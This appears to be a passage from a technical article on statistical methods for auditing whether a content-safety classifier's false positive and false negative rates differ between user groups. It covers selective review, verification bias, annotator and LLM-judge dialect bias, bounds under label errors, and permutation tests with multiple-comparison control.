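Fisher's test on the reviewed messages gives a p-value below 0.0001, and more data would make this false alarm more likely. Selective review can also hide a real gap. If the true FPR is 2% in A and 1% in B, but reviewers see 20% of A's unflagged messages and 10% of B's, the FPR among reviewed messages is about 9% in both groups.

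User reports can easily produce unequal ratios. Suppose reviewers see every flagged message, but see an unflagged one only if somebody reports it. Hostile users report 2% of group A's harmless messages, while people report 1% of group B's. If the true FPR is 1% in both groups, the sampled rates are 34% in A and 50% in B. The classifier appears to treat group A better because A faces more malicious reporting.

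### One sampling rule can give two ratios

Applying the same rule to everyone doesn't guarantee equal ratios if the rule depends on the classifier's score. Suppose the classifier flags scores of 0.5 and above, and reviewers see:

- every flagged message
- 20% of messages that score between 0.2 and 0.5
- 1% of messages that score below 0.2

The FPR is again 1% in both groups. But among unflagged benign messages, 30% of group A's and 5% of group B's fall in the middle band. Reviewers see 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7% of A's unflagged benign messages and 1.95% of B's. The review ratios are about 15 for A and 51 for B, and the sampled FPRs are 13% and 34%.

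Group B appears to have a much higher error rate, even though group A's harmless messages come close to the threshold more often. These near misses lead to extra reviews, which enlarge A's denominator and so lower its measured error rate.

Shuffling within score bands can't fix this because the score determines the flag, so every message within a band has the same outcome and there is nothing to compare. Stratifying helps when review depends on something else, such as topic. If the review ratio is the same for both groups within each topic, shuffling within topics gives an exact test of whether the groups have equal FPRs within each topic.

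### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers know this problem as verification bias. Doctors often give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose screening test was abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical cancer screening programme with 500 patients:

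| Imaging result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

An abnormal image corresponds to a flag, and cancer to a harmful message. Among patients who had a biopsy, the FPR is 25/60, or 42%, and the FNR is 5/55, or 9%. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that patients with the same imaging result have the same rate of cancer whether or not they had a biopsy. That implies about 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal images and 50 among the 400 normal ones. The corrected FPR is 9% and the corrected FNR is 43%, so the test raises few false alarms but misses many cancers, the reverse of what the uncorrected figures suggest.

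The mistake used to be common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The correction works better for false positives than for false negatives. In this example, the corrected FNR depends on five cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal images. If there had been two cancers instead of five, the FNR would have been 23% rather than 43%, and with none it would have been zero. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test, and the 95% confidence intervals for the corrected AUC contained the true value only 77% of the time.

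An audit of false negative rates has the same weakness. If a group has 100 harmful messages among 10,000 unflagged ones, a random review of 1% of the unflagged messages will find about one harmful message. If the review ratios were equal, a permutation test would still be exact but would have very little power.

### Case-control studies

Epidemiologists also select on the outcome deliberately. In a case-control study, they compare people who have a disease (the cases) with a sample of people who don't (the controls) to see how many in each set had some exposure. According to the encyclopedia entry *Odds Ratio*, Jerome Cornfield first recognized the value of the odds ratio for such studies in 1951. In an audit, flagged benign messages are the cases, unflagged benign messages are the controls, and the writer's group is the exposure.

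Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*, explain the reasoning with a table of counts. Suppose *a* exposed and *b* unexposed people get the disease, while *c* exposed and *d* unexposed people do not. The population odds ratio is *ad/bc*. If researchers sample controls without regard to exposure, the ratio of unexposed to exposed controls estimates *d/c*, so the sample odds ratio estimates *ad/bc*.

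Selection can create an association if it depends on both exposure and outcome. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, give the example of a medical database that is more likely to include both people with a certain exposure and people with an unrelated disease. Within the database, the exposure and the disease will typically appear to be associated. They prove that researchers can still test for no association if selection depends on the outcome but doesn't depend on exposure among people with the same outcome. Equal review ratios are a slightly weaker requirement, since they allow one group to be reviewed more overall.

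Kerr and colleagues also describe the case-cohort design, which compares the cases with a random sample of the whole population, cases included. It estimates the ratio of the two risks directly. An auditor could use this design on a platform that reviews every flagged message and separately labels a random sample of all traffic. In the running example, the estimated ratio would be 9.5/6.5, or about 1.46. Because some messages may be in both sets, the analysis needs special formulas.

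### Designing the review

The simplest remedy is to set one review rate for flagged messages and another for unflagged ones, use the same two rates for both groups, and select each message independently at random. The test is then exact, and this can greatly reduce the number of messages that need review.

Take FPRs of 0.05% and 0.1%, for which Fisher's test needed about 51,000 benign messages per group. The classifier would wrongly flag about 26 in one group and 51 in the other. Reviewing all of these and a random 1% of the unflagged messages takes about 1,100 reviews instead of 102,000, plus one for each flagged message that turns out to be harmful. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately

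√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d),

where a to d are the four counts of flagged and unflagged benign messages in the two groups. Here it rises by only about 3%, because the scarce flags account for nearly all of it. When flags are rare, reviewing one unflagged benign message for each flagged one raises the standard error by about 41% compared with labelling everything. Reviewing four for each flagged one raises it by about 12%.

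Equal review quotas can make two groups with the same false positive rate (FPR) appear to have different ones. Suppose each group has 100,000 benign messages and an FPR of 1%, so the classifier wrongly flags 1,000 in each. It also correctly flags 3,000 harmful messages in group A and 1,000 in group B. If reviewers take 500 flagged and 500 unflagged messages from each group, they see one in eight of A's flagged messages and one in four of B's. About 125 of A's 500 flagged messages are benign, compared with 250 of B's. If nearly all the unflagged messages are benign, the sampled FPRs are 20% and 33%. This difference comes entirely from the classifier's precision, which is 75% in A and 50% in B. Reviewing a fixed percentage of messages avoids this bias, although taking exactly that percentage instead of drawing independently for each message tends to make the test conservative.

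If reviewers see only flagged messages, every benign message in the sample was flagged, so the sampled FPR is 100% in both groups. The auditor can still test precision, or count confirmed false positives as a share of all messages sent. Shuffling group labels among all messages gives an exact test of whether that share is equal in the two groups. The share is close to the FPR when harmful messages are rare, but can mislead when they aren't. With an FPR of 1% in both groups, the share is 0.98% in a group where 2% of messages are harmful and 0.90% in one where 10% are.

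### Correcting for unequal review

When the review rates differ but the auditor knows them, weighting can recover the true FPRs. Each reviewed message gets a weight of 1 divided by its probability of review, and the estimated FPR is the total weight of flagged benign messages divided by the total weight of all benign ones. In the example with 5% and 10% review, group A's estimate is

100 / (100 + 495 × 20) = 1%,

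and group B's is 100 / (100 + 990 × 10), also 1%.

To test for a gap, the auditor shuffles the group labels, keeping each message's weight and outcome together, and divides the weighted gap by its estimated standard error. The test is exact only if weights and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both groups, which is generally false when review rates differ. Otherwise, the test is valid in large samples by Chung and Romano's theorem. The weighted test that performed well in Toth's simulation of selection by outcome is also justified only for large samples.

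Very uneven weights make the estimates unstable. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, multiplying the sampling weight by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. Messages with a zero chance of review are a bigger problem, because weighting the reviewed messages cannot account for them.

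If the review rates depend only on the group and the flag, an exact test is still possible. When the true FPRs are equal, the odds ratio in the reviewed sample is k_A / k_B, which is 20/10 = 2 in the example. The auditor can use the noncentral hypergeometric distribution to test for an odds ratio of 2 instead of 1. The reviewed counts give an odds ratio of (100/495) / (100/990), which is exactly 2, so there is no sign of a gap. Discarding a random half of B's reviewed unflagged messages would also equalize the ratios, but it would waste labels and make the result depend on the random draw.

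Nobody knows the probability that a message will be reviewed through a report or appeal, so the auditor can ask how different the review ratios would have to be to change the conclusion. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* does this for a health survey in which only some people agreed to let researchers link their medical records. The odds ratio between smoking and a bowel examination was 0.76 among those who agreed and 0.69 among everyone, and the study concluded that only extreme patterns of consent could have reversed the association.

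The running example would be much more fragile. If its labels had come from selective review, a review ratio 1.5 times as high in group A as in group B would explain the whole gap. A ratio only 1.1 times as high would bring "no gap" inside the 95% interval. That could happen if reviewers saw 9% of A's unflagged benign messages and 10% of B's.

Platform logs record whether each message was reviewed, even when it has no reference label, so an auditor can compare review rates for flagged and unflagged messages in each group before looking at any verdicts. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) makes a similar check at an earlier stage, testing whether preprocessing keeps an unequal share of each language group's content before classification. Matching review rates are reassuring if the platform chose messages at random, but less so if users chose them by reporting, because one group's reports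 may consist mostly of harmful messages and the other's mostly of harmless ones.

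## When reference labels or group labels are wrong

Even when reviewers label every message, some labels may be wrong. In the running example, some of the 1,000 messages labelled benign in each group may be harmful. Flagging those messages is correct, but an auditor who trusts the labels counts each flag as a false positive.

### How missed harm turns into false positives

Let f be a group's true FPR and d the classifier's detection rate, which is 1 − FNR. Let w be the share of the group's "benign" labels that are wrong. If the label errors are unrelated to the classifier's verdicts on messages of the same true class, then

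observed FPR = (1 − w) × f + w × d.

Since d is usually far larger than f, a small w can matter a great deal. Take a classifier with an FPR of 5% and a detection rate of 80% in both groups, and let 6% of the benign labels be wrong in group A and 2% in group B:

- Group A: 0.94 × 5% + 0.06 × 80% = 9.5%
- Group B: 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 80% = 6.5%

These are the rates in the running example, where the two groups have the same true FPR. Shuffling the 2,000 messages still gives an exact test of whether the classifier flags messages *labelled* benign equally often in both groups. The classifier does not, so rejecting that hypothesis is correct. But an auditor who reads the result as a gap in true FPRs will raise a false alarm in about two samples out of three, and more often with more data.

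This can happen even when the annotators treat both groups the same way. Suppose they miss 20% of harmful messages in each group and never call a benign message harmful. If 25% of group A's messages are harmful, then out of every 1,000 messages the annotators label 750 benign ones and 50 harmful ones as benign, so w is 50/800, or 6.25%. If 10% of group B's messages are harmful, w is 20/920, or 2.2%. The observed FPRs are then 9.7% for group A and 6.6% for group B.

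The problem remains even when harm is rare, because the FPR may be tiny too. With the same annotators and a true FPR of 0.05% in both groups, the observed FPR is about 0.13% in a group where 0.5% of messages are harmful and about 0.07% in a group where 0.1% are. The first group's FPR therefore appears to be nearly twice the second's.

False negative rates are instead distorted mainly by benign messages that annotators label harmful, because the classifier correctly passes most of these messages and each pass counts as a miss. Suppose the true FNR is 20% and the true FPR is 5% in both groups, and annotators label 20% of harmful messages benign and 1% of benign messages harmful. If 1% of a group's messages are harmful, more than half of its "harmful" labels are wrong and its observed FNR is 61%. If 5% are harmful, the observed FNR is 34%. For rare kinds of harm, an audit of misses probably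 needs much more accurate labels than an audit of false alarms.

### What exchangeability requires of the errors

A shuffle of the labelled-benign messages tests equal true FPRs exactly only if equal true FPRs guarantee equal observed ones. Leaving aside coincidences in which two biases cancel, that requires:

- the same share of wrong "benign" labels in both groups,
- the same chance that the classifier flags a wrongly labelled message in both groups, and
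- no difference between the groups in how wrong "harmful" labels fall on flagged and unflagged messages.

The first condition concerns the chance that a message is harmful given its label. Studies of annotators usually report the reverse, the chance of a wrong label given whether the message is actually harmful. The two can differ greatly between groups with different amounts of harmful material.

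Theorem 2 in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) depends on this distinction. The paper defines noise rates as the chance of a wrong label given the true class and the group. Under the theorem, if these rates are the same in every group, a classifier with equal error rates across groups on the noisy labels also has equal true error rates.

The example above gives a counterexample if the observed FPR is 9.5% in both groups, the annotators still miss 20% of harmful messages in both groups, and the detection rate is still 80%. Solving the formula for f then gives a true FPR of 4.8% in group A and 7.9% in group B.

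The trouble comes from a lemma behind the theorem. Its proof assumes that, given the noisy label, the classifier's verdict doesn't depend on the true class. For an audit, this would mean that among messages labelled benign, the classifier is no more likely to flag the harmful ones than the others. Wang and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that the classifier learned only from noisy labels. That could be true of a model that has memorised its training data and is tested on the same data, but on new messages a useful classifier should be more likely to flag the harmful ones, even among those labelled benign. The paper also assumes that label errors don't depend on a message's features, given its true class and group. If both assumptions held and there were any label noise, the classifier couldn't tell harmful messages from benign ones.

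The theorem does hold if one instead defines the noise rate as the share of items with each label that are mislabeled, and still assumes that errors are unrelated to features. So an auditor who relies on "equal noise" has to show that benign labels are equally likely to be correct in both groups. Showing that the annotators are equally skilled isn't enough.

Even random labeling mistakes can affect groups differently. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped up to 30% of test labels at random without changing the model. In all six tasks, the smallest group's calibration error (how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies) changed by a larger percentage than the largest group's. In an income prediction task, flipping 10% of labels changed calibration error by at least 20%. Adebayo and colleagues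 attribute the pattern to group size. The effect on error rates also depends on each group's mix of harmful and benign messages. In the example with 25% and 10% harmful messages, flipping 5% of all labels at random turns equal FPRs of 5% into observed rates of 6.3% and 5.4%, regardless of group size.

### Shared mistakes can hide a gap

The formula above assumes that annotators and the classifier make mistakes independently, but the same words may mislead both. For example, an annotator and the classifier might both label a benign message in dialect as harmful because its wording seems aggressive. The classifier's false positive would then be counted as a true positive.

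Suppose the true FPR is 12% in group A and 6.5% in group B. Annotators label B's messages perfectly but call half of A's wrongly flagged messages harmful. Out of every 1,000 benign messages from A, the classifier flags 120, and annotators call 60 of those harmful. That leaves 60 flags among 940 messages labeled benign, or 6.4%, which almost entirely hides the true gap of 5.5 points. The mislabeled messages are missing from the sample just as unreviewed messages are, with the same effect on the odds of a flag.

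Showing reviewers the classifier's verdict could produce this pattern too, if they tend to defer to it. Auditors should hide the flag.

### Evidence that labels depend on dialect and group

Language models now do much of the labelling, and the largest recent test suggests that dialect affects their judgments. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models from nine organisations the same texts in standard English and in African American Vernacular English. On 20 pairs of messages, 18 of the 19 models judged the dialect version toxic more often, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. All 19 judged it angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points. First names had much smaller effects. For example, models judged people with names common among Black Americans to be aggressive 1.2 points more often than people with names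 common among white Americans.

The effect was consistent across models, so switching to another judge may not help. Its size on real traffic is less certain, because the experiment used only 20 messages and produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features. Törnberg also thinks the usual check, comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small sample, is unlikely to reveal such biases. The arithmetic supports this. If a judge wrongly flags 14% of one group's benign messages and 5% of the other's, a check of 50 benign messages per group will find about seven errors in the first group and two or three in the second, which is not a significant difference.

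Human labels aren't a neutral standard either. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,000 toxicity ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group a post was about and half from other people. The two sets of annotators disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, particularly posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but they more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. An auditor therefore can't correct for the bias by adjusting every group's labels in the same direction. These results concern the group a post mentions, while most of the audit problems here concern the group its writer belongs to.

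The best-known evidence on writers' dialect is older. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 experiment by Sap and co-authors in which annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. In a 2022 study by Sap and others, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Such annotators could distort an audit by removing some of the false positives from the dialect group's benign set and leaving anti-Black messages in the benign sets of whichever groups send them.

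*Rejected Dialects* (2025) traces part of the problem to non-speakers, who often perceive African American Language as obscene. Using annotators who speak the dialect should therefore help, but they won't always agree on the right label. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), annotators labelled emotions in tweets, many of them in African American Vernacular English. Their average Cohen's kappa was only 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that contrasting insiders with outsiders hides disagreement within communities, particularly over slurs that some members have reclaimed.

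An auditor can at least record where labels come from. On the review form in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), annotators first state whether they speak the dialect. They can then mark a tweet as containing "potentially toxic wording, but non-toxic meaning". The audit needs labels based on meaning, and this option identifies tweets that the classifier is likely to flag wrongly because of their wording.

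### Bounds on the true rates

Without better labels, an auditor can still work out which true error rates are possible. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) gives bounds for predictions of reoffending, where the label is a new arrest and some people reoffend without being caught. In a safety classifier audit, harmful messages labeled benign are the equivalent of these uncaught reoffenders.

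If a group has F flagged and U unflagged messages with benign labels, and H of them are really harmful, then

(F − H) / (F + U − H) ≤ true FPR ≤ F / (F + U − H),

provided that H is no larger than F or U. The lower bound is the case in which the classifier flagged every hidden harmful message, and the upper bound is the case in which it flagged none. With 60 hidden harmful messages in group A and 20 in group B, the running example gives:

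| | Lowest true FPR | Highest true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 35/940 = 3.7% | 95/940 = 10.1% |
| Group B | 45/980 = 4.6% | 65/980 = 6.6% |

The true gap in these 2,000 messages could be anything from 5.5 points against group A to 2.9 points against group B. The bounds are sharp, so only more information about the errors can narrow them.

It helps to know what share of the hidden messages the classifier flags. Fogliato and colleagues show that the true FPR is below the observed one exactly when this share exceeds the observed FPR. For group A, the share must exceed 9.5%, which any decent classifier should achieve. If the share is 80% in both groups, the classifier flags 48 of A's hidden messages and 16 of B's, and both true FPRs are exactly 5%. If the share is 50%, the true FPRs are 6.9% for A and 5.6% for B, so some of the gap remains. The lower share may be more realistic, because messages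 that annotators mislabel are probably harder for the classifier too.

The false negative rate (FNR) has similar bounds. If group A also had 200 messages labelled harmful, of which the classifier missed 40, the observed FNR would be 20%. With the 60 hidden messages added, the true FNR could be anywhere from 40/260 (15%) to 100/260 (38%).

Correcting for label errors can also widen a gap. Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed the COMPAS criminal risk score assuming that white defendants really reoffend as often as black defendants, which requires about 12% of white defendants to have reoffended undetected. For most ways of dividing these undetected reoffenders between high and low risk scores, the racial disparities in error rates were larger than those observed.

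These bounds assume that label errors go in only one direction, that is, that annotators never label a benign message harmful. The evidence on dialect makes that doubtful. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) notes that existing sensitivity analyses of classifier bias share this assumption, and develops a model that allows errors in both directions. An auditor can also extend the bounds by hand. If ten of group A's flagged messages labeled harmful are actually benign, A's highest possible FPR rises to 105/950, or 11.1%.

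### Seven labels can overturn the result

Another way to measure fragility is to count how many wrong labels would change the conclusion. If reviewers decide that six of group A's flagged messages were harmful, 89 flags remain among 994 messages, and Fisher's two-sided p-value against group B's 65 in 1,000 is 0.044. With seven, it is 0.053 and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level. (Doubling the one-sided p-value instead gives 0.049 and 0.058.) The result would also lose significance if annotators had wrongly labeled six of group B's flagged messages harmful.

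Heng and Shaw (2022), in *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework for Randomized Experiments*, call the smallest such count the minimal alteration number. The corresponding warning accuracy is the highest label accuracy at which the conclusion could still be wrong. For seven labels out of 2,000, it would be 99.65%. Their method covers errors in a study's outcome, so it applies directly to an audit of precision, where the reference label is the outcome. In an audit of FPRs, the outcome is the flag, and a wrong label adds a message that doesn't belong in the comparison, but the counting works in much the same way.

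Even when a p-value is small, a few wrong labels can overturn the result. In one of Heng and Shaw's examples, the only treated person has the outcome and the 1,000 untreated people don't. The p-value is 1/1,001, yet a single wrong diagnosis would erase the evidence. They also construct two studies of 17 people each, where fewer errors would overturn the result with the smaller p-value (1/144, against 1/100 for the other).

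Their main application is a trial of the drug finasteride, which reduced prostate cancer overall but seemed to increase its most dangerous form. Doctors diagnosed high-grade tumours in 280 of 4,358 men on the drug and 237 of 4,679 on placebo (p = 0.007). Researchers later suspected that the difference came from the diagnoses, since a drug can change an organ in ways that make tumours easier to find. In an analysis that ignores study sites, 19 wrong diagnoses in the drug group would be enough to make the result non-significant.

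The count is a worst case because it assumes that all the label errors fall where they affect the result most, but this is plausible in the running example. If the classifier detects 80% of harmful messages, it would flag about seven of nine harmful messages mislabeled as benign in group A. A label error rate of 0.9% in A and zero in B could therefore be enough to make the difference between the groups no longer significant.

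Heng and Shaw suggest checking the most influential cases first, which here are group A's flagged messages. This is an efficient way to find out whether the result is fragile. But correcting only those labels can move the gap in only one direction, so any correction has to cover both groups.

### Restoring the guarantee with a second review

Better labels for part of the sample can make the test exact again. The auditor needs a second review careful enough that its labels can be treated as correct, and has to choose the messages for it at random. The simplest option is to run Fisher's test only on the rechecked messages that turn out to be benign, which is exact but leaves the rest of the data unused.

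A more powerful method treats the number of hidden harmful messages as unknown and takes the worst case over its plausible values:

1. Before looking at the results, choose a small probability β, such as 0.001.
2. Recheck a random sample of flagged messages and a random sample of unflagged ones from each group.
3. From these samples, build a confidence set for the four numbers of hidden harmful messages (flagged and unflagged, in A and in B) that contains all four true values with probability at least 1 − β.
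4. For each combination in the set, remove that many messages from the table and calculate Fisher's p-value.
5. Report the largest of these p-values plus β.

If the set contains the true numbers, one of the tables in step 4 is the correct one, so the largest p-value is at least as large as the p-value from perfect labels. The set omits them with probability at most β, and adding β accounts for that risk. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most the stated level at any sample size. Unlike the formula for the observed FPR, this guarantee doesn't require label errors to be unrelated to flags, because the probability in step 3 comes entirely from the auditor's random draw.

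Every flagged message is worth rechecking, as there are few of them and they matter most. Suppose reviewers recheck all 160 in the running example, plus 200 unflagged messages from each group. They find three harmful messages among A's flags, two among B's, and none among the unflagged messages. For β = 0.001, split equally between the groups, B could still have up to 31 hidden harmful messages among its 935 unflagged ones. In the worst case, B has all 31 and A has none, which leaves A with 92 flags in 997 messages and B with 63 in 967. The final p-value is about 0.03, so the result still holds, and reviewers have checked 560 messages instead of 2,000.

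If the gap had instead come from harmful messages mislabeled as benign, 48 among A's flags and 16 among B's, rechecking the flagged messages would have revealed the errors. The rates would have fallen to 47/952 and 49/984, both about 5%. In either case, reviewers should see the flagged and unflagged messages mixed together, without the classifier's verdict or the first annotator's label.

The procedure as described covers only messages labelled benign. If annotators also label some benign messages as harmful, the auditor should also draw random samples from the messages labelled harmful, use them to estimate how many of those messages could plausibly be benign, and add those numbers back into the table.

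Companies that use a language model as the judge can correct for its mistakes in a similar way, but the existing methods are approximate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. They use a small set of human labels to estimate how often the judge catches failures (its TPR) and how often it raises false alarms (its FPR). They then compare the judge's overall failure count with a limit adjusted to

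judge's FPR + (judge's TPR − judge's FPR) × original limit,

with an extra margin for uncertainty in the two estimates. The paper describes this as finite-sample control of type I errors. However, its theorem allows the error rate to exceed the stated level by an amount that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes, so the test isn't exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may be poor for rare failures or tiny calibration sets, and suggest exact binomial bounds for those cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the same two kinds of label by maximum likelihood.

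Using a judge doesn't always give more power than using human labels alone. By the formula in *Noisy but Valid*, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% gives more power when the failure rate and the limit are both near 25%, but less when they are both near 5%, because about half of the failures it flags are then false alarms. An auditor comparing user groups would also have to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each group, given what Törnberg found about dialect.

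### When the group labels are guesses

Platforms rarely know which dialect a user speaks or what their first language is. Auditors often infer these from the text, and some of their guesses will be wrong.

Wrong group labels are harmless if the errors are unrelated to the flag, meaning that the detector mislabels flagged and unflagged messages from the same group equally often. Epidemiologists call this non-differential misclassification. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)'s *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* says that it mostly biases results towards no effect. If both true groups have the same FPR, both inferred groups have that FPR too, so the permutation test stays exact. *Marginal Independence and Sensitivity-Adjusted Residual-Covariance Testing under Additive Measurement Error* (2026) proves a more general version.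 If each variable's errors depend only on its own true category, independence in the true table carries over to the observed one, and a permutation test needs no correction. This doesn't apply to wrong reference labels in an audit of FPRs, because those labels determine which messages are in the table.

Wrong group labels reduce the test's power, as *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* and *Enhancing the Power of Genetic Association Studies* both point out. Let a be the share of messages assigned to group A that really come from A, and b the same share for B. The observed gap is the true gap multiplied by a + b − 1. If 90% of the assignments to each group are correct, a true gap of 3 percentage points shrinks to 2.4, and the number of messages needed for 80% power rises from about 1,280 per group to about 2,000.

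Errors in group labels shrink the measured gap in error rates more when one group is small. Suppose 5% of messages come from group A and the rest from group B, and a detector correctly labels 90% of A's messages and 95% of B's. Fewer than half of the messages it assigns to A really come from A, and a true gap of 3 percentage points is measured as about 1.4.

The dangerous case is a detector that responds to the same words as the classifier. Take 1,000 benign messages from each of two groups, with a true FPR of 8% in both, and let the detector sort them like this:

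| | From group A | From group B | Total assigned to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 76 of 80 | 19 of 80 | 95 |
| Not flagged | 828 of 920 | 77 of 920 | 905 |

In the running example, there is no true gap between the groups, but the classifier has flagged 95 of the 1,000 messages the detector assigned to A and 65 of the 1,000 it assigned to B. The detector sorts 90.4% of messages correctly in each group, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The auditor can see it only by comparing the detector's error rates on flagged and unflagged messages. The detector puts 24% of B's flagged messages in group A, but only 8% of B's unflagged ones.

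This is a false alarm if the auditor reports it as a gap between communities of people. But the classifier does flag messages that *look* like group A's dialect more often, whoever wrote them, and the shuffle is an exact test for that difference.

Human readers used in place of a detector also disagree about group labels. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), raters judged whether texts were in African American Language, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for a yes-or-no judgment and 0.36 on the full four-point scale. It is better to ask users which group they belong to. If asking everyone is impractical, the auditor can ask a random subset and base the test on those who answer, provided that willingness to answer doesn't depend on being flagged. Ethayarajh also recommends annotating group membership for only a subset and reporting an interval to show the remaining uncertainty.

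If group labels have to be inferred, the auditor can guess a user's group from messages outside the audit sample, so that one flagged word can't determine both the verdict and the group label for the same message. A user's general style may still affect both, so the auditor should use any available self-reports to compare the detector's error rates on flagged and unflagged messages. The worst-case method for reference labels also works for group labels, with the numbers of wrongly assigned messages as the unknowns. For other biases in how people come to be in a group, *Exact, Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies of Contingency Tables* (2025) calculates exact worst-case p-values, including for tables with more than two groups or outcomes.

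## Testing many groups and testing repeatedly

An exact test limits the chance of a false alarm for a single comparison made once. An auditor who compares each of ten language groups with everyone else, on both false positives and misses, makes 20 comparisons. If the classifier treats every group alike and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

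### Any false alarm, or a small share of them

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, distinguishes two main ways to control this risk. Controlling the familywise error rate keeps the chance of *any* false alarm below a limit such as 5%. Controlling the false discovery rate, which is more lenient, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the auditor reports.

The simplest familywise method is Bonferroni's, which divides the level by the number of tests. With 20 comparisons at the 0.05 level, a p-value has to be 0.0025 or less for its test to reject. Holm's method rejects at least as often with the same guarantee. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

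Benjamini and Hochberg's method, the usual one for controlling the false discovery rate, also sorts the p-values, but compares them with 0.05/20, 2 × 0.05/20, up to 20 × 0.05/20. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit, and reports the corresponding gap and every gap with a smaller p-value. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

Controlling the false discovery rate suits a first screen of 200 language groups, where a false alarm leads only to a follow-up audit. If the auditor plans to publish a claim about a particular group, it is better to control the familywise error rate.

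Stricter significance levels also require more shuffles. The smallest possible p-value from m random shuffles is 1/(m + 1), so a Bonferroni test of 20 comparisons at an overall level of 0.05 needs at least 399 shuffles to reject any null hypothesis.

### One shuffle for every comparison

Bonferroni's method is wasteful when comparisons overlap, because it allows for 20 separate chances of a false alarm even if several tests nearly always agree. A permutation method that the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young set out in a 1993 book takes the overlap into account. For several groups and both error types, it works like this:

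1. List every comparison in advance. For each one, compute the absolute gap divided by its standard error, so that large and small groups are on the same scale.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the benign messages and, separately, among the harmful ones.
3. Recompute all the statistics from this one shuffle, and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m largest values.
5. For each real comparison, count how many of the m largest values are at least as big as its own statistic. If the count is b, the adjusted p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

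The auditor compares the adjusted p-values directly with 5%. If all groups have the same FPR and the same FNR, and the messages are independent, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5% at every sample size. This is because a false alarm requires the largest observed statistic to rank in the top 5% of the largest statistics from the permutations, and a permutation test is exact for the largest statistic just as it is for any other.

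A real gap in FNR can't cause a false alarm about FPR. The test shuffles harmful and harmless messages separately, so errors on harmful messages don't distort the shuffled FPR gaps, and including the FNR gaps in the maximum can only make the test stricter. However, a real gap involving one group can cause a false alarm about other groups.

### When a third group differs

Suppose three groups have ten benign messages each, and the classifier flags five in group A, one in B and none in C. The groups are equal in size, so the auditor can use the gap in flag counts without dividing by a standard error. There are 593,775 ways to place six flags among 30 messages:

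| Flags per group, in any order | Largest gap | Arrangements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 630 | 0.1% |
| 5, 1, 0 | 5 | 15,120 | 2.5% |
| 4, 2, 0 | 4 | 56,700 | 9.5% |
| 4, 1, 1 or 3, 3, 0 | 3 | 106,200 | 17.9% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 324,000 | 54.6% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 91,125 | 15.3% |

The gap between A and C is five flags. The largest gap is at least that big in 15,750 arrangements, so the adjusted p-value is 0.027. The gap between A and B is four flags, which gives an adjusted p-value of 0.122.

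But 0.027 is smaller than the two-sided p-value of 0.033 that Fisher's test gives if the auditor drops group B and shuffles only the 20 messages from A and C. Adjusting for three comparisons shouldn't make the evidence look stronger. It does here because the shuffle mixes B's messages into A and C, which is valid only if B has the same FPR as they do. The 0.027 is good evidence that the three rates are not all equal, but it isn't an exact p-value for A against C.

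This can cause false alarms. Suppose A and C both have an FPR of 20% and 100 benign messages each, while B has an FPR of 2% and 1,000 messages. The shuffled versions of A and C then have an FPR of about 5%, and the gap between them varies much less than the real one. An auditor who uses raw gaps will wrongly report a difference between A and C about a quarter of the time. Dividing each gap by a standard error computed from the two groups being compared removes most of the problem in large samples.

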